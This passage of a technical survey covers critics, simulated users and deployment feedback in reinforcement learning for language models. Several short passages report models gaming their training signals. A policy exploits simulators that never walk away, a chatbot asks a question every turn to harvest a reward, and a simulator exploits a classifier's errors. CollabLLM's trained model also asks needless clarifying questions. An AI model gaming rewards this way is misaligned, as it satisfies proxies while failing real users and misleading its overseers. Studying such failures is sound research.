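Policy updates depend on differences between values, so a critic needs to rank alternatives correctly. In 2024, Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether PPO critics for maths could do this. Using the seven-billion-parameter model DeepSeekMath, they stopped solutions at intermediate steps and had the policy finish each one 256 times. The share of correct answers gave a close estimate of the partial solution's true value.

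The critic's accuracy (how often it came within 0.05 of that value) rose slowly during training and peaked at about 65%. VinePPO replaces the critic with the average result of new continuations, nine by default, and its accuracy was 70–90%. An average of nine results can't fall within 0.05 of 0.5, since the closest possible values are 4/9 and 5/9, so much of VinePPO's accuracy must come from steps where success or failure was already nearly certain.

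The critic did worse at ranking. When choosing the best of five possible next steps, it did about as well as chance for most of training, while VinePPO usually picked the best one.

These critics had an explained variance between 0.7 and 0.9, which is usually taken as a sign of good training. Explained variance is the share of the variation in final rewards that a critic's values account for, and it can be this high even if the critic is useless at ranking possible next steps. Suppose that a policy solves half of all problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that only distinguishes the easy problems from the hard ones will have an explained variance of 0.81, but it will assign the same value to every possible next step in a given problem. GRPO gets the same information about difficulty from its group average, without a critic.

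VinePPO's extra continuations made each update up to twice as slow with the seven-billion-parameter model and up to five times as slow with a smaller one. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time PPO took with the larger model and a third with the smaller. The extra computation was worthwhile because it assigned credit more accurately than PPO's critics did.

These results are a couple of years old and cover only maths. The ordinary critics that Shan and colleagues trained in 2026 picked the best of eight candidates 20% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random choice.

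### Why does training work without a critic?

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit, so classical theory suggests it should struggle with long tasks. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) argues that backpropagation already carries much of the information a critic would provide.

In a transformer, each token's internal representation depends on those of earlier tokens through attention. When an update changes the probability of a late token, the gradient also flows back to the earlier positions that influenced it. If $h_t$ is the representation at position $t$ and $\ell_t$ is the log-probability of the token written there, the signal that reaches $h_t$ is

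$$\hat\lambda_t = \hat A_t\,\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial h_t} + J_t^{\top}\,\hat\lambda_{t+1},$$

where $J_t$ measures how $h_{t+1}$ responds to a small change in $h_t$. The derivative of future reward with respect to the current state obeys a recursion of the same form. In an idealised model where everything is differentiable, its average is exactly the gradient of the value function.

Real models choose discrete tokens, and gradients can't pass through that choice. Asadulaev and colleagues show that the missing part of the gradient is at most proportional to the square root of the policy's entropy, so it is small when the model is nearly certain of each token.

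They tested their formula on 20 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model with one billion parameters. The task was to copy a label (A, B, C or D) from the prompt. The formula's predictions of how much each checkpoint would gain from GRPO had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the actual gains. They call the set-up "partially toy-like". The answer is a single token, so the task doesn't involve assigning credit over a long sequence.

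The recursions also differ in that GRPO's signal tracks how earlier representations affect the probability of the tokens the model wrote, while the value gradient tracks how they affect the reward. In conversations, backpropagation also treats the user's messages as fixed text. If a better question from the model would have drawn a more useful answer from the user, no gradient passes through that change, even when the model is certain of its own tokens.

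*The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) offers a simpler explanation. Successful and failed attempts at the same problem share many tokens. Training makes these tokens more likely in the successes and less likely in the failures, so the changes largely cancel, and the remaining update falls on the tokens that distinguish good attempts from bad ones. In the paper's experiments, tokens that became more likely had higher values than those that became less likely, in both successful and failed attempts. Training also improved when each update kept attempts at the same prompt together or balanced successes with failures.

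There is probably less to cancel in conversations, because two conversations with the same opening may have little in common once the user has replied, whereas two attempts at a proof are about the same problem throughout.

### When the critic is the cheaper option

GRPO needs several attempts at the same prompt, and a real customer provides only one. Even if the trainer could group eight similar customers, it would have to wait for the slowest. If each has a 10% chance of taking more than a week to finish, the group has a 57% chance of taking more than a week.

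Paying people for their time also changes the cost comparison. At a hypothetical wage of $20 an hour, the 85 hours of human play that PPO would need for each update in Twenty Questions would cost $1,700. A critic that halved the number of games would save $850 per update, enough to rent two GPUs at $3 an hour each for about 140 hours.

SAO learns from one attempt per prompt and can use each attempt as soon as it finishes. Hou and colleagues compared it with a version of GRPO that had the same protection against outdated data. SAO scored 74.8% and GRPO 70.8% on BeyondAIME, a benchmark of hard maths problems, which the models solved with Python. On SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, the scores were 29.8% and 27.0%. The critic may not account for the whole difference, because SAO's batches contained 128 different problems, while GRPO's contained 16 with eight attempts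 at each.

However, the critic clearly mattered when there was only one attempt per prompt. Replacing it with the average of each problem's eight most recent rewards cut the BeyondAIME score to 55.3%. Hou and colleagues pretrain the critic on a lot of data, update it twice for every policy update and freeze its attention layers. With only one critic update per policy update, the score was 69.8%. Freezing the attention layers made almost no difference on BeyondAIME but added nearly seven points on AIME 2025, another maths benchmark.

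Another experiment simulated users whose tastes change. A language model judged writing and rewarded first a cute style, then a melodramatic one and finally a classical one. SAO adapted faster than training with a running average of the last 128 rewards, which still reflected the old preference after each switch.

The more recent *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) weakens the argument that learning from one attempt per prompt requires a critic. It reports that training this way without a critic works for long runs and large models. The method limits the extra influence that long failed attempts would otherwise have on the update. However, it doesn't try to estimate how much each turn contributed, which a critic can do.

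### Training the critic first

*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the unreliable early period by training the critic before reinforcement learning starts and then freezing it. The method, DVPO, uses the data that would normally train a reward model. The critic also receives samples of the policy's other answers, which provide some information about how that policy behaves.

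On held-out preference data, the frozen critic for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was 68.1% accurate, compared with 60.6% for the critic trained with PPO. DVPO also used 30–40% less memory and took 30–45% less time than existing methods.

Huang and colleagues argue that when the preference data are fixed, a critic trained during reinforcement learning can't learn anything new about what people prefer, because its training signal comes only from the reward model. This argument is reasonable for single replies, but in a conversation the critic also has to predict how users will respond, and new conversations provide new evidence about that.

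A frozen critic will also go out of date as the policy improves. In the deposit example, it would keep undervaluing questions after the policy had learned to use the answers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their critic may fail when conditions change a lot, and suggest refreshing it periodically.

A reward model could even serve as the critic. Ordinary reward models are trained to score only the finished reply, so their outputs at earlier tokens mean little. Developers could also train the output at each earlier token to match the final score, as in Monte Carlo estimation, or the next token's output, as in TD learning. The output at any token would then estimate the final score, as a critic's does.

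### Letting the critic reason

Shan and colleagues suspect that ordinary critics fail partly because they must produce a value in one pass through the network. Judging whether a half-finished proof will succeed may require working out the rest of it, and a single pass allows only a fixed number of sequential steps. Complexity theory supports this, because some value functions are as hard to compute as any problem solvable in polynomial time, and a transformer of any size probably can't solve all such problems in a single pass.

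Their experiments fit this explanation. One-pass critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters had similar errors, and results varied widely between random seeds. Critics that could reason in words first had lower errors at every size, and the errors shrank as the models grew.

Their generative critic reads the problem and the partial solution, along with the policy's size and recent success rate. It writes out its reasoning and then gives the chance of success as a whole number from 0 to 10. If $\hat v$ is this number divided by 10 and $r$ is the eventual result (1 or 0), the critic earns a reward of

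$$1 - (r - \hat v)^2.$$

The average reward is highest when $\hat v$ equals the true probability of success, so the critic has no incentive to exaggerate.

This critic picked the best of eight candidates 33% of the time, up from 20% for the one-pass version. Training with it raised average accuracy on the six maths benchmarks to 51.9%, about 1.5 points above VC-PPO, though GRPO still did better on AIME 2025. Each iteration took 2.1 times as much compute as one of PPO's.

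Simply asking a strong model to estimate values worked poorly. Even with the information about the policy, GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained critic, which started from a much smaller model. GPT-5 may well have understood the maths, but it had to predict whether a particular weaker model would succeed. In a conversation, a critic would also have to predict the user's behaviour.

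### Turns, tokens or both

Li and colleagues think token-level critics struggle because a step within a reply adds one token to the state, while a step between replies adds a whole message from the user or a tool. Their method, Turn-PPO, estimates one value at the end of each incoming message and assigns a single advantage to the model's whole reply. Since there are few turns, they could lower $\lambda$ to 0.9 while still letting the final reward affect the advantages of early turns.

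Turn-PPO's clearest benefit was stability. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, GRPO training collapsed with both models tested. With the larger model, PPO reached an average reward of 2.90 using a token-level critic and 3.74 using a turn-level critic. In WebShop, the turn-level critic was ahead by at most 0.03. Both critics remained sensitive to their settings, and their learning rates had to be roughly five to ten times the policy's.

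Hou and colleagues, by contrast, got better results with a token-level critic. After 400 training steps on maths with Python, the model trained with it scored 66.8% on BeyondAIME, compared with 62.8% for the better of two turn-level versions. SAO skips tool outputs when it computes advantages, which removes some of the mismatch that Li and colleagues describe. The tasks also differ, since a turn in Sokoban is a short action, while a turn in a maths problem may contain a long argument with both good and bad steps.

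Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, combine the two kinds of credit. One network estimates separate values for turns and tokens, and token $j$ of reply $k$ receives

$$A_{k,j} = A^{\text{turn}}_k + \alpha\big(A^{\text{token}}_{k,j} - \bar A^{\text{token}}_k\big),$$

where the bar marks the average over the reply. Suppose a reply has a turn advantage of 0.256, and three tokens with advantages of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1. With $\alpha = 1$, they receive 0.456, 0.256 and 0.056. The turn value decides how good the reply was overall, and the token values only redistribute credit within it. In WebShop, subtracting the average raised the success rate from 55.0% to 72.8%.

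VETTA also uses a smaller critic. Chen and colleagues kept only the first two of the 28 transformer blocks in the critic's copy of the language model. This cut the time spent on the critic by 87% in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, and by 91% in WebShop, and success rates rose slightly. This fits Shan and colleagues' finding that larger one-pass critics were no more accurate. If extra size doesn't help, the memory objection applies mainly to critics that are larger than necessary.

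The table compares these methods with GRPO and an ordinary critic. Each row uses a different test, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Test | GRPO | Ordinary critic | Changed critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVPO | Single chat replies (Arena-Hard) | 34.1 | 36.3 | 39.2 |
| Generative critic | Maths, average of six benchmarks | 50.2 | 50.4 | 51.9 |
| Turn-PPO | Online shopping (WebShop) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
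| VETTA | Simulated science tasks (ScienceWorld) | 38.1 | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Most of VETTA's lead in the last row comes from valuing turns, since Turn-PPO scored 50.7 on the same test. Chen and colleagues chose a different $\alpha$ for several of the tasks, and their error bars reflect repeated tests of one trained model, not repeated training runs. A lead of one or two points could therefore be due to chance.

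None of these tests involves a conversation with a user. DVPO was tested on chat, but each episode ends after one reply. The other three use maths problems or simulated environments that follow fixed rules, and a critic that is accurate in a simulated web shop may still be inaccurate when the user is an annoyed customer.

### Criticism in words

Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) come closer to dialogue in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, where they test their method on reasoning, web browsing and tool use that includes talking to a user. They argue that a single number gives a language model too little information about how to improve. In the deposit example, a value of 0.40 shows that answering at once is mediocre, but a critic that writes "the user may mean a flat, so find out who has the money" also suggests a better reply.

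The critic learns to describe what will probably happen after a reply. Its training target combines the actual next turn with the critic's own description of what would follow from there. This is TD learning with text in place of numbers, so it can use old conversations. To judge a reply, the system samples several of these predicted futures and summarises them in a critique. The model then rewrites its reply using the critique, and training teaches the policy to produce the rewritten version directly. One language model does all of this, with different prompts.

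This could help with good replies that the policy almost never gives. CHAI can only choose among its frozen model's candidates, but a written critique can propose a question that isn't in any of them.

Hong and colleagues report substantial improvements over earlier training methods, but their method still depends on the critic predicting the future correctly. If the critic wrongly predicts that customers will welcome a question, the rewritten replies will ask more questions, and the TD target can pass the same error back to earlier turns. Correcting the error requires conversations in which someone reacts to those questions.

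## Can simulated users stand in for real people during training?

In most experiments so far, a language model wrote the user's messages. This makes training affordable, but the policy learns what works on the simulator, and that may not work on people.

### Building a simulated user

The simplest simulator is an ordinary chat model prompted to play a user. The prompt gives it a goal that the assistant can't see and may add a persona, such as an impatient person who wants short answers. The conversation ends when the simulator writes an end marker or the conversation reaches a turn limit.

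*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) compares such role-playing models with a fine-tuned simulator. The simulator is a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the users' messages in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Each simulated user also gets a goal that another model summarised from a real conversation.

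With either kind of simulator, a trainer can run as many conversations as needed, return to any turn and see the outcome within minutes. Simulated conversations are also cheaper. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reports that a maths-tutoring conversation cost $5.33 with a person and $0.09 with the best simulator. At those prices, the 10,000 conversations needed to detect a 2-point difference between two replies would cost $900 instead of $53,300.

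### CollabLLM: scoring a reply by what follows it

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, used a simulator to train a model that helps people write, code and solve maths problems. They score each reply with a "multiturn-aware reward",

$$\mathrm{MR}(a_t \mid s_t, g) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau \mid g)\big],$$

where $g$ is the user's hidden goal and $\tau$ is the conversation so far, the reply and a simulated continuation. This is an estimate of the reply's Q-value for a user with that goal. The reward for a conversation has three parts:

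$$R(\tau \mid g) = R_{\text{task}}(\tau, g) - \min\big(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens}(\tau),\, 1\big) + R_{\text{judge}}(\tau).$$

The first part measures success, such as whether the final code passes its tests. The second penalises long conversations, and the third is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was.

Finishing every conversation would be expensive, so the simulation stops after a few more turns and the reward is based on the conversation up to that point. The reward therefore misses any later benefit, which a critic could have estimated. Simulating more turns generally worked better, but Wu and colleagues found two turns a good compromise between performance and cost.

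In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't request. Another first asks about the user's preferences. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code, but both replies got a task score of zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. With two or three simulated turns, the question scored much higher.

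The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. They first trained it to imitate the highest-scoring replies, or used DPO on pairs of better and worse replies. They then continued training on new simulated conversations, with PPO or DPO. The table gives results for the version that used DPO in the second stage. Document scores measure overlap with a target article, and the interactivity ratings are for the document task.

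| Model | Documents | Code | Maths | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 46 |
| Prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 62 |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 92 |

The paper's main reported gain, an 18.5% improvement in task performance over the prompted model, amounts to two to four points per task. Interactivity scores rose far more, but the training reward included a similar rating.

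The trained model also asks for clarification more often when it doesn't need to. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10% before training, and on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%.

#### Two hundred people writing documents

The researchers then recruited 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each person worked with one of the three assistants for at least eight turns. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%, and people finished 10.4% faster than with the untrained model. Of those who used CollabLLM, 56.9% rated their document between 9 and 10, compared with 39.3% for the untrained model. The prompted model took the most time, and one participant complained that it asked "the same questions over and over". Some people also complained that CollabLLM asked them to repeat information.

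This is good evidence that a model can learn something useful for people from a simulated user. It is weaker evidence that looking ahead helps, because the human study did not include assistants trained on immediate rewards, which did worse in simulation. The participants also rated their own documents, which they didn't need outside the study.

### How do simulated users differ from people?

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared real and simulated users directly in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and shop customers, and replaced its simulated customer with 451 people. The people and 31 simulators worked through the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The table gives the percentage of user messages with each feature.

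| Feature of the message | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Polite | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| Switches to another approach | 8.4 | 19.1 |

Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once and rarely blamed the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest ones. Real customers may be harder to serve than the human participants, who were also playing a role and had no money or holiday at stake.

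#### Mistakes and dialects

People make more mistakes than simulated users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. The user was responsible for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated users. A policy trained in simulation therefore gets less practice at noticing that a user has misread something or left out part of the request.

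The gap also depends on who the user is. Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 retail tasks on which the agent's success with a simulated user averaged 50%. Its success averaged 50.6% with American speakers of Standard English, but 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English and 33.4% with those aged 55 or over.

The study also reports that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on moderately difficult ones. Part of this may be regression to the mean, because the researchers sorted tasks by only five simulated runs, and some tasks may have failed all five by chance.

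#### Patience

Many simulated users can't lose interest, because their instructions give them a goal and they stop only once they have reached it. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied what happens when a customer is free to refuse. It used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in 374 of these conversations, a simulator read the real conversation up to that point and wrote the customer's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages.

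Among customers who never paid, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Where one real customer wrote "Busy", the simulated customer asked "How much?" After a sales pitch, 45% of real messages showed the customer considering the purchase, compared with 75% of simulated ones. An agent trained on this simulator would learn that pitching works much better than it does.

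Chen also told the simulator it was allowed to be bored or impatient. This nearly removed the average bias, but the simulator was still slightly too keen compared with non-buyers and now too reluctant compared with buyers. Chen concludes that prompting shifts the error without removing it.

Even a perfect simulator would seem too keen when compared with customers who didn't buy, and too reluctant when compared with those who did. Suppose that after a certain history, half of customers reply with interest and later buy, while the other half refuse. A simulator that shows interest half the time matches them exactly, but it shows more interest than the non-buyers and less than the buyers, because both groups have the same history up to that point. For training, the simulator only needs to get the proportions right after each history. The excess interest after a pitch is a real fault, but the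 comparison by eventual outcome doesn't prove that a better prompt couldn't fix it.

### Generated personas and other repairs

One way to make simulated users less alike is to have a language model invent a varied population. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, using about a million personas from six models. The simplest personas contained only facts sampled from census data, such as age, sex, race and state. In the others, a model added progressively more detail, from income and job to political views and finally a free-form description.

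The researchers then asked models to vote and answer surveys as these people. The results generally moved further from reality as models wrote more of each persona. The Democrats won every state in the simulated 2024 US presidential election when one Llama model wrote free-form descriptions of the voters. The personas also became more cheerful and more likely to choose an environmentally friendly car or a liberal arts degree.

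These results come from multiple-choice questions, so they don't measure how a persona would behave in conversation. But they show that adding detail can make a simulated population less accurate even as each persona becomes more vivid. A trainer who needs varied users should base the proportions of different kinds of users on data about real people where possible.

Simulated users work better when their profiles are based on real people. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations between people and AI assistants about maths problems and documents. They then gave a simulator a description of each person's habits, such as message length and how they give feedback. This brought the simulator's ratings of the assistants closer to people's ratings, raising the rank correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents, where 1 would mean the same order. However, a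 model had extracted each profile from the conversation that the simulator was about to re-enact, and a trainer doesn't have that information about a new user.

Telling a simulator to be more realistic can make it less so. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of the simulator's habits became more human, but its overall score for similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Groups of people score 92.7 when compared with one another.

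Making simulated users vaguer isn't a simple fix either. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained some agents with simulated users who leave information out. In one test, those agents' performance fell less than other agents' did when the user became vague, but only because they had done worse with clear users to begin with.

### How a policy exploits a simulator

An inaccurate simulator changes which behaviour earns the most reward. In the deposit example, 10% of users leave when the model asks a question, and those who stay get a correct answer 80% of the time. Suppose a second question would raise this to 84% but make 10% of the remaining users leave. With real users, asking one question solves 72% of problems and asking two solves $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.84 = 68\%$. With a simulated user who never leaves, those figures become 80% and 84%. The policy will learn to ask twice, and training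 on more simulated conversations will only reinforce this mistake.

Suh and colleagues tested for this kind of failure by training copies of one three-billion-parameter assistant against different simulators, with everything else the same. Two language models scored each finished conversation. The table gives each assistant's average score, out of 100, with simulators that were used in its training and with simulators that weren't.

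| Who plays the user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Another fine-tuned simulator, new to all three | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the role-player gained 20 points with its training partner but only 12 with the others. The one trained with the fine-tuned simulator gained at least 20 with all three.

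The researchers then had 283 people write documents with two assistants at a time. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-player to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons against the untrained one and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-player.

Testing on an unfamiliar simulator ranked the assistants correctly but exaggerated the weaker one's progress. That assistant gained 12 points with the new simulator but none with people. The same two judges scored the conversations in training and in these tests, so the assistant may have adapted to the judges' scoring as well as to the simulated user.

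The simulator's realism also mattered more than its size. Using a larger model to role-play the user didn't significantly improve the assistant, but enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's win rate against the untrained assistant from 67.9% to 75.0%. The tasks came from real chatbot users, and other models were the judges.

CollabLLM also learned from a role-playing model, yet people liked the result. The two studies differ in their base models, simulators and rewards, so role-playing may be good enough for some set-ups. Another difference is that participants in the CollabLLM study rated a whole conversation, while those in the later study chose between two replies at every turn, and each choice decided how the conversation continued. A reply that asks a question may do badly in a turn-by-turn comparison if the question only helps three turns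 later.

Fine-tuning on human messages doesn't always make simulated users more realistic. In the τ-bench study, four models specialised in imitating people resembled them less than most of the prompted models did. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the specialised models are bad at following complicated instructions, such as which flight to book and what to do if it's full. One of these models sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent instead of the customer.

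The simulator can also learn to exploit flaws in its training signal. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) trains a simulator to produce conversations that a classifier will label as real. If the classifier isn't retrained along the way, the simulator learns to exploit its errors, and the simulated conversations become easier to tell apart from real ones.

### EIBench: a simulator that also supplies the reward

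No program can check the outcome of an emotional conversation, so some simulators also report how the user feels. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,222 scenarios for such conversations, 213 of them for testing. The model may have to comfort someone, refuse a demand politely, repair trust after its own mistake or get to know a stranger.

A language model plays the user and tracks two numbers between 0 and 100, one for negative emotion $e$ and one for the relationship $c$. After each reply it receives, it writes a short explanation, updates both numbers, answers in character and decides whether to end the conversation. Each scenario defines a starting state, a realistic good outcome and a breakdown. The final score is 0 for no change, 100 for reaching the good outcome and −100 for the breakdown.

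The changes along the way also serve as a reward for each turn:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{-\Delta e_t}{100} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\Delta c_t}{100}.$$

If a reply lowers negative emotion from 80 to 68 and raises the relationship from 30 to 38, it receives a reward of 0.10. MICA also rewards changes in the user's state, but it uses a separate judge to rate them, whereas here the simulator both plays the user and rates the changes.

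Zhu and colleagues combine these rewards with GRPO's usual advantage for the whole conversation:

$$A_t = A_{\text{conversation}} + \alpha\,(r_t - \bar r),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average turn reward in that conversation and $\alpha$ is 15. Suppose three replies earn 0.10, 0.02 and −0.06. Their average is 0.02, so the adjustments are +1.2, 0 and −1.2. They add up to zero, which means the turn rewards only move credit between replies and the final score still decides how good the conversation was.

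With this method, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from −22.4 to +22.4. It reached only −4.9 without the turn rewards and +10.0 when the researchers didn't subtract the average. The turn rewards measure only the immediate change in the user's state, so a refusal that annoys the user now but earns respect later gets a lower reward for its own turn. In the refusal scenarios, which were the hardest, all 15 existing models tested left the user worse off on average, and the trained model scored just +0.2.

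#### Did the gains carry over?

The researchers repeated the test with a simulator from another company, DeepSeek. The trained model scored +16.6, up from −23.7 before training, and about nine-tenths of the gain from the original test carried over. The gain shrank most in the comforting and getting-to-know-you scenarios, where success depends more on which responses a particular simulator rates as warm.

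They also compared the simulators' rankings of the 15 existing models with human choices, using more than 4,000 annotations. The rank correlation was 0.82 for the training simulator and 0.70 for DeepSeek's. Each simulator was biased towards its own model, so the researchers left that model out of the simulator's comparison. DeepSeek's model came second with its own simulator but tenth with the training simulator. Google's Gemini models did better with people than with either simulator, perhaps because these models often speak as if they and the user face the problem together.

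A high rank correlation is stronger evidence that the simulator can compare existing models than that it can judge a model trained with it, because none of the 15 models had learned from thousands of conversations with that simulator. The human ranking didn't include the trained models, so their score of +22.4 is still a language model's estimate of how a person would feel.

#### More simulators, or more people?

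Testing agents on many simulators makes a good result less likely to depend on one model's quirks. *MIMESIS* (2026) tested agents with nine user models not used in training. The agents scored higher overall with all nine when they had been trained with a specially trained nine-billion-parameter simulator instead of GPT-5.5. But language models share many habits, such as politeness, so a test that uses only language models won't catch a policy that exploits those habits.

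Zhou and colleagues recommend running broad comparisons in simulation, having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain, and checking whether the two rank the agents in the same order. It makes sense to repeat this comparison several times during a training run. If the simulated score keeps rising while people's ratings stay flat, the policy has probably started to exploit the simulator.

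### Outcomes that a simulator can't supply

Simulation works best when a program can check the result, such as whether the code passes its tests or the booking is in the database. Even then, the check may not match what the user cares about. In the τ-bench study, people rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures. They rated a third of the conversations it had marked as successes as failures or only partial successes. Some people may not have noticed a wrong booking. In other cases, the agent had correctly explained that the rules didn't allow the request, or had solved the problem in a way the benchmark didn't expect.

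Simulated users can easily generate satisfaction ratings, but those ratings are harder to trust. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) takes the reward directly from the simulator. Assistants trained this way met more of a benchmark's requirements than those trained with an external judge, and the method uses much less computing. However, when one model both plays the user and sets the reward, any error in how it represents people's preferences affects both the simulated user's replies and the reward.

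Whether a student will pass next month's exam is much harder to simulate. A language model playing a struggling student can usually do the maths already and is only imitating someone who can't. Its weights don't change during the lesson, and it doesn't forget anything over the following weeks. The trainer could give it an exam straight afterwards, but the mark would depend on how well the model predicts such a student would do. If it predicts that clear explanations produce learning, a tutor that explains everything will get a high reward, even if real students would have learned more by working it out themselves.

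Whether a user comes back is even harder to predict, because it depends on things outside the conversation, such as a rival product, a busy week or a friend's advice. A simulator can answer "Would you use this again?", but in the τ-bench study GPT-5.1 gave much higher ratings than the people who had used the agent. Developers have to deploy the model and wait to see which users return.

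## What can be learned from real conversations after deployment?

After deployment, developers can see how people with real problems react to an assistant instead of guessing. But most users never rate a reply, and the most important outcomes usually come last.

### What users leave behind

| Signal | When it arrives | What biases it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a suggestion, or asking for another | Within seconds | It reflects a first impression, before faults show |
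| Rating or emoji | Within seconds, or at the end | Few people rate, and they may not be typical |
| Correction | In the next message | People who give up don't correct anything |
| Resolved case | After hours or days | A customer who gives up can look satisfied |
| Purchase | After minutes or weeks | Some customers had already decided to buy |
| Return visit | After days or months | Habit, rival products and unsolved problems also matter |

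Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about one reply in 1,000. Ratings can also be too uniform to help much. Chai, an app for chatting with virtual friends and fictional characters, asks for a star rating on 5% of replies. According to Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, 84% of those ratings are the maximum four stars.

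Users correct a model far more often than they praise it. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. In 26.5% of them, the user tried again with a clarification or other feedback, while only 1.25% expressed praise. After the fifth turn, retries rose to 83% of messages. Satisfied users have probably left by then, so long conversations contain an unusually large share of failures.

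It is hard to tell why a user stops writing. Irvine and colleagues assume the user has lost interest, which makes sense for entertainment but not for a support desk, where a short conversation may be the best kind. Conversation length also depends on more than the content of the reply. When they added a one-second delay on Chai, conversations became 3% shorter, so a better but slower model could look worse.

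### A Q-function trained on real chats

In two studies, MIT researchers put more than 40 chatbots online, logged what people wrote to them, and trained a Q-function on the conversations. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) used 14,232 pairs of a user message and a reply, and *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) used 45,179. The chatbots were recurrent networks, an older kind of language model.

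As in ILQL, each token is an action, and TD learning passes credit back across turns. Most of the rewards come from the user's next message, such as its positive tone or how often it contains "ha".

The researchers added a KL penalty to keep the chatbot close to an ordinary language model. Without the penalty, the chatbot exploited a reward for asking questions by asking one every turn, in phrases such as "where did you say to me?" The researchers also ran the target network several times with random parts switched off and used the lowest estimate, to avoid overestimating the value of replies missing from the logs.

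In the 2020 study, 80 people talked to the chatbots and rated them on five seven-point scales. Plain Q-learning scored a total of 8.7, and the best version with a KL penalty scored 12.2. The original language model, without reinforcement learning, scored 16.0. Yet the versions with the penalty drew more laughter and more positive messages from users than the original model did.

Training with the Q-function therefore improved what the researchers had rewarded but made the conversations worse. Diversity dropped the most, because the trained chatbots repeated themselves. When Jaques and colleagues trained on one reward at a time, a reward for avoiding repetition worked best, with a total of 15.5, compared with 14.5 for users' up and down votes. Users had voted too rarely to provide a good training signal, even though the instructions asked them to vote.

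### Return visits on Chai

Irvine and colleagues used a simpler method with many more people. A six-billion-parameter chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and a small reward model chose which one to send. The chatbot itself didn't change. They tested three reward models, each on a separate group of new users, and compared these groups over 30 days with a group that had no reward model. The table gives the percentage changes.

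| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6 | +12.1 |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6 | +24.7 |
| Both | +16.8 | +30.3 |

This is a one-step reward with a short look ahead, since whether the user writes again depends on what happens after the reply. It doesn't use a value function for the rest of the conversation.

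Of the three reward models, the one that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. A developer who measured only conversation length would have chosen it. Each retention figure has an error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first two rows is fairly convincing, but the gap between the last two could be chance.

### Hearts and goodbyes

In Meta's experiment, Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million replies to predict whether a reply would receive a heart. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to write replies that scored well on this reward and on separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. The heart reward covers only a single reply, not the conversation that follows.

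In a live test, they randomly assigned users to one of three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

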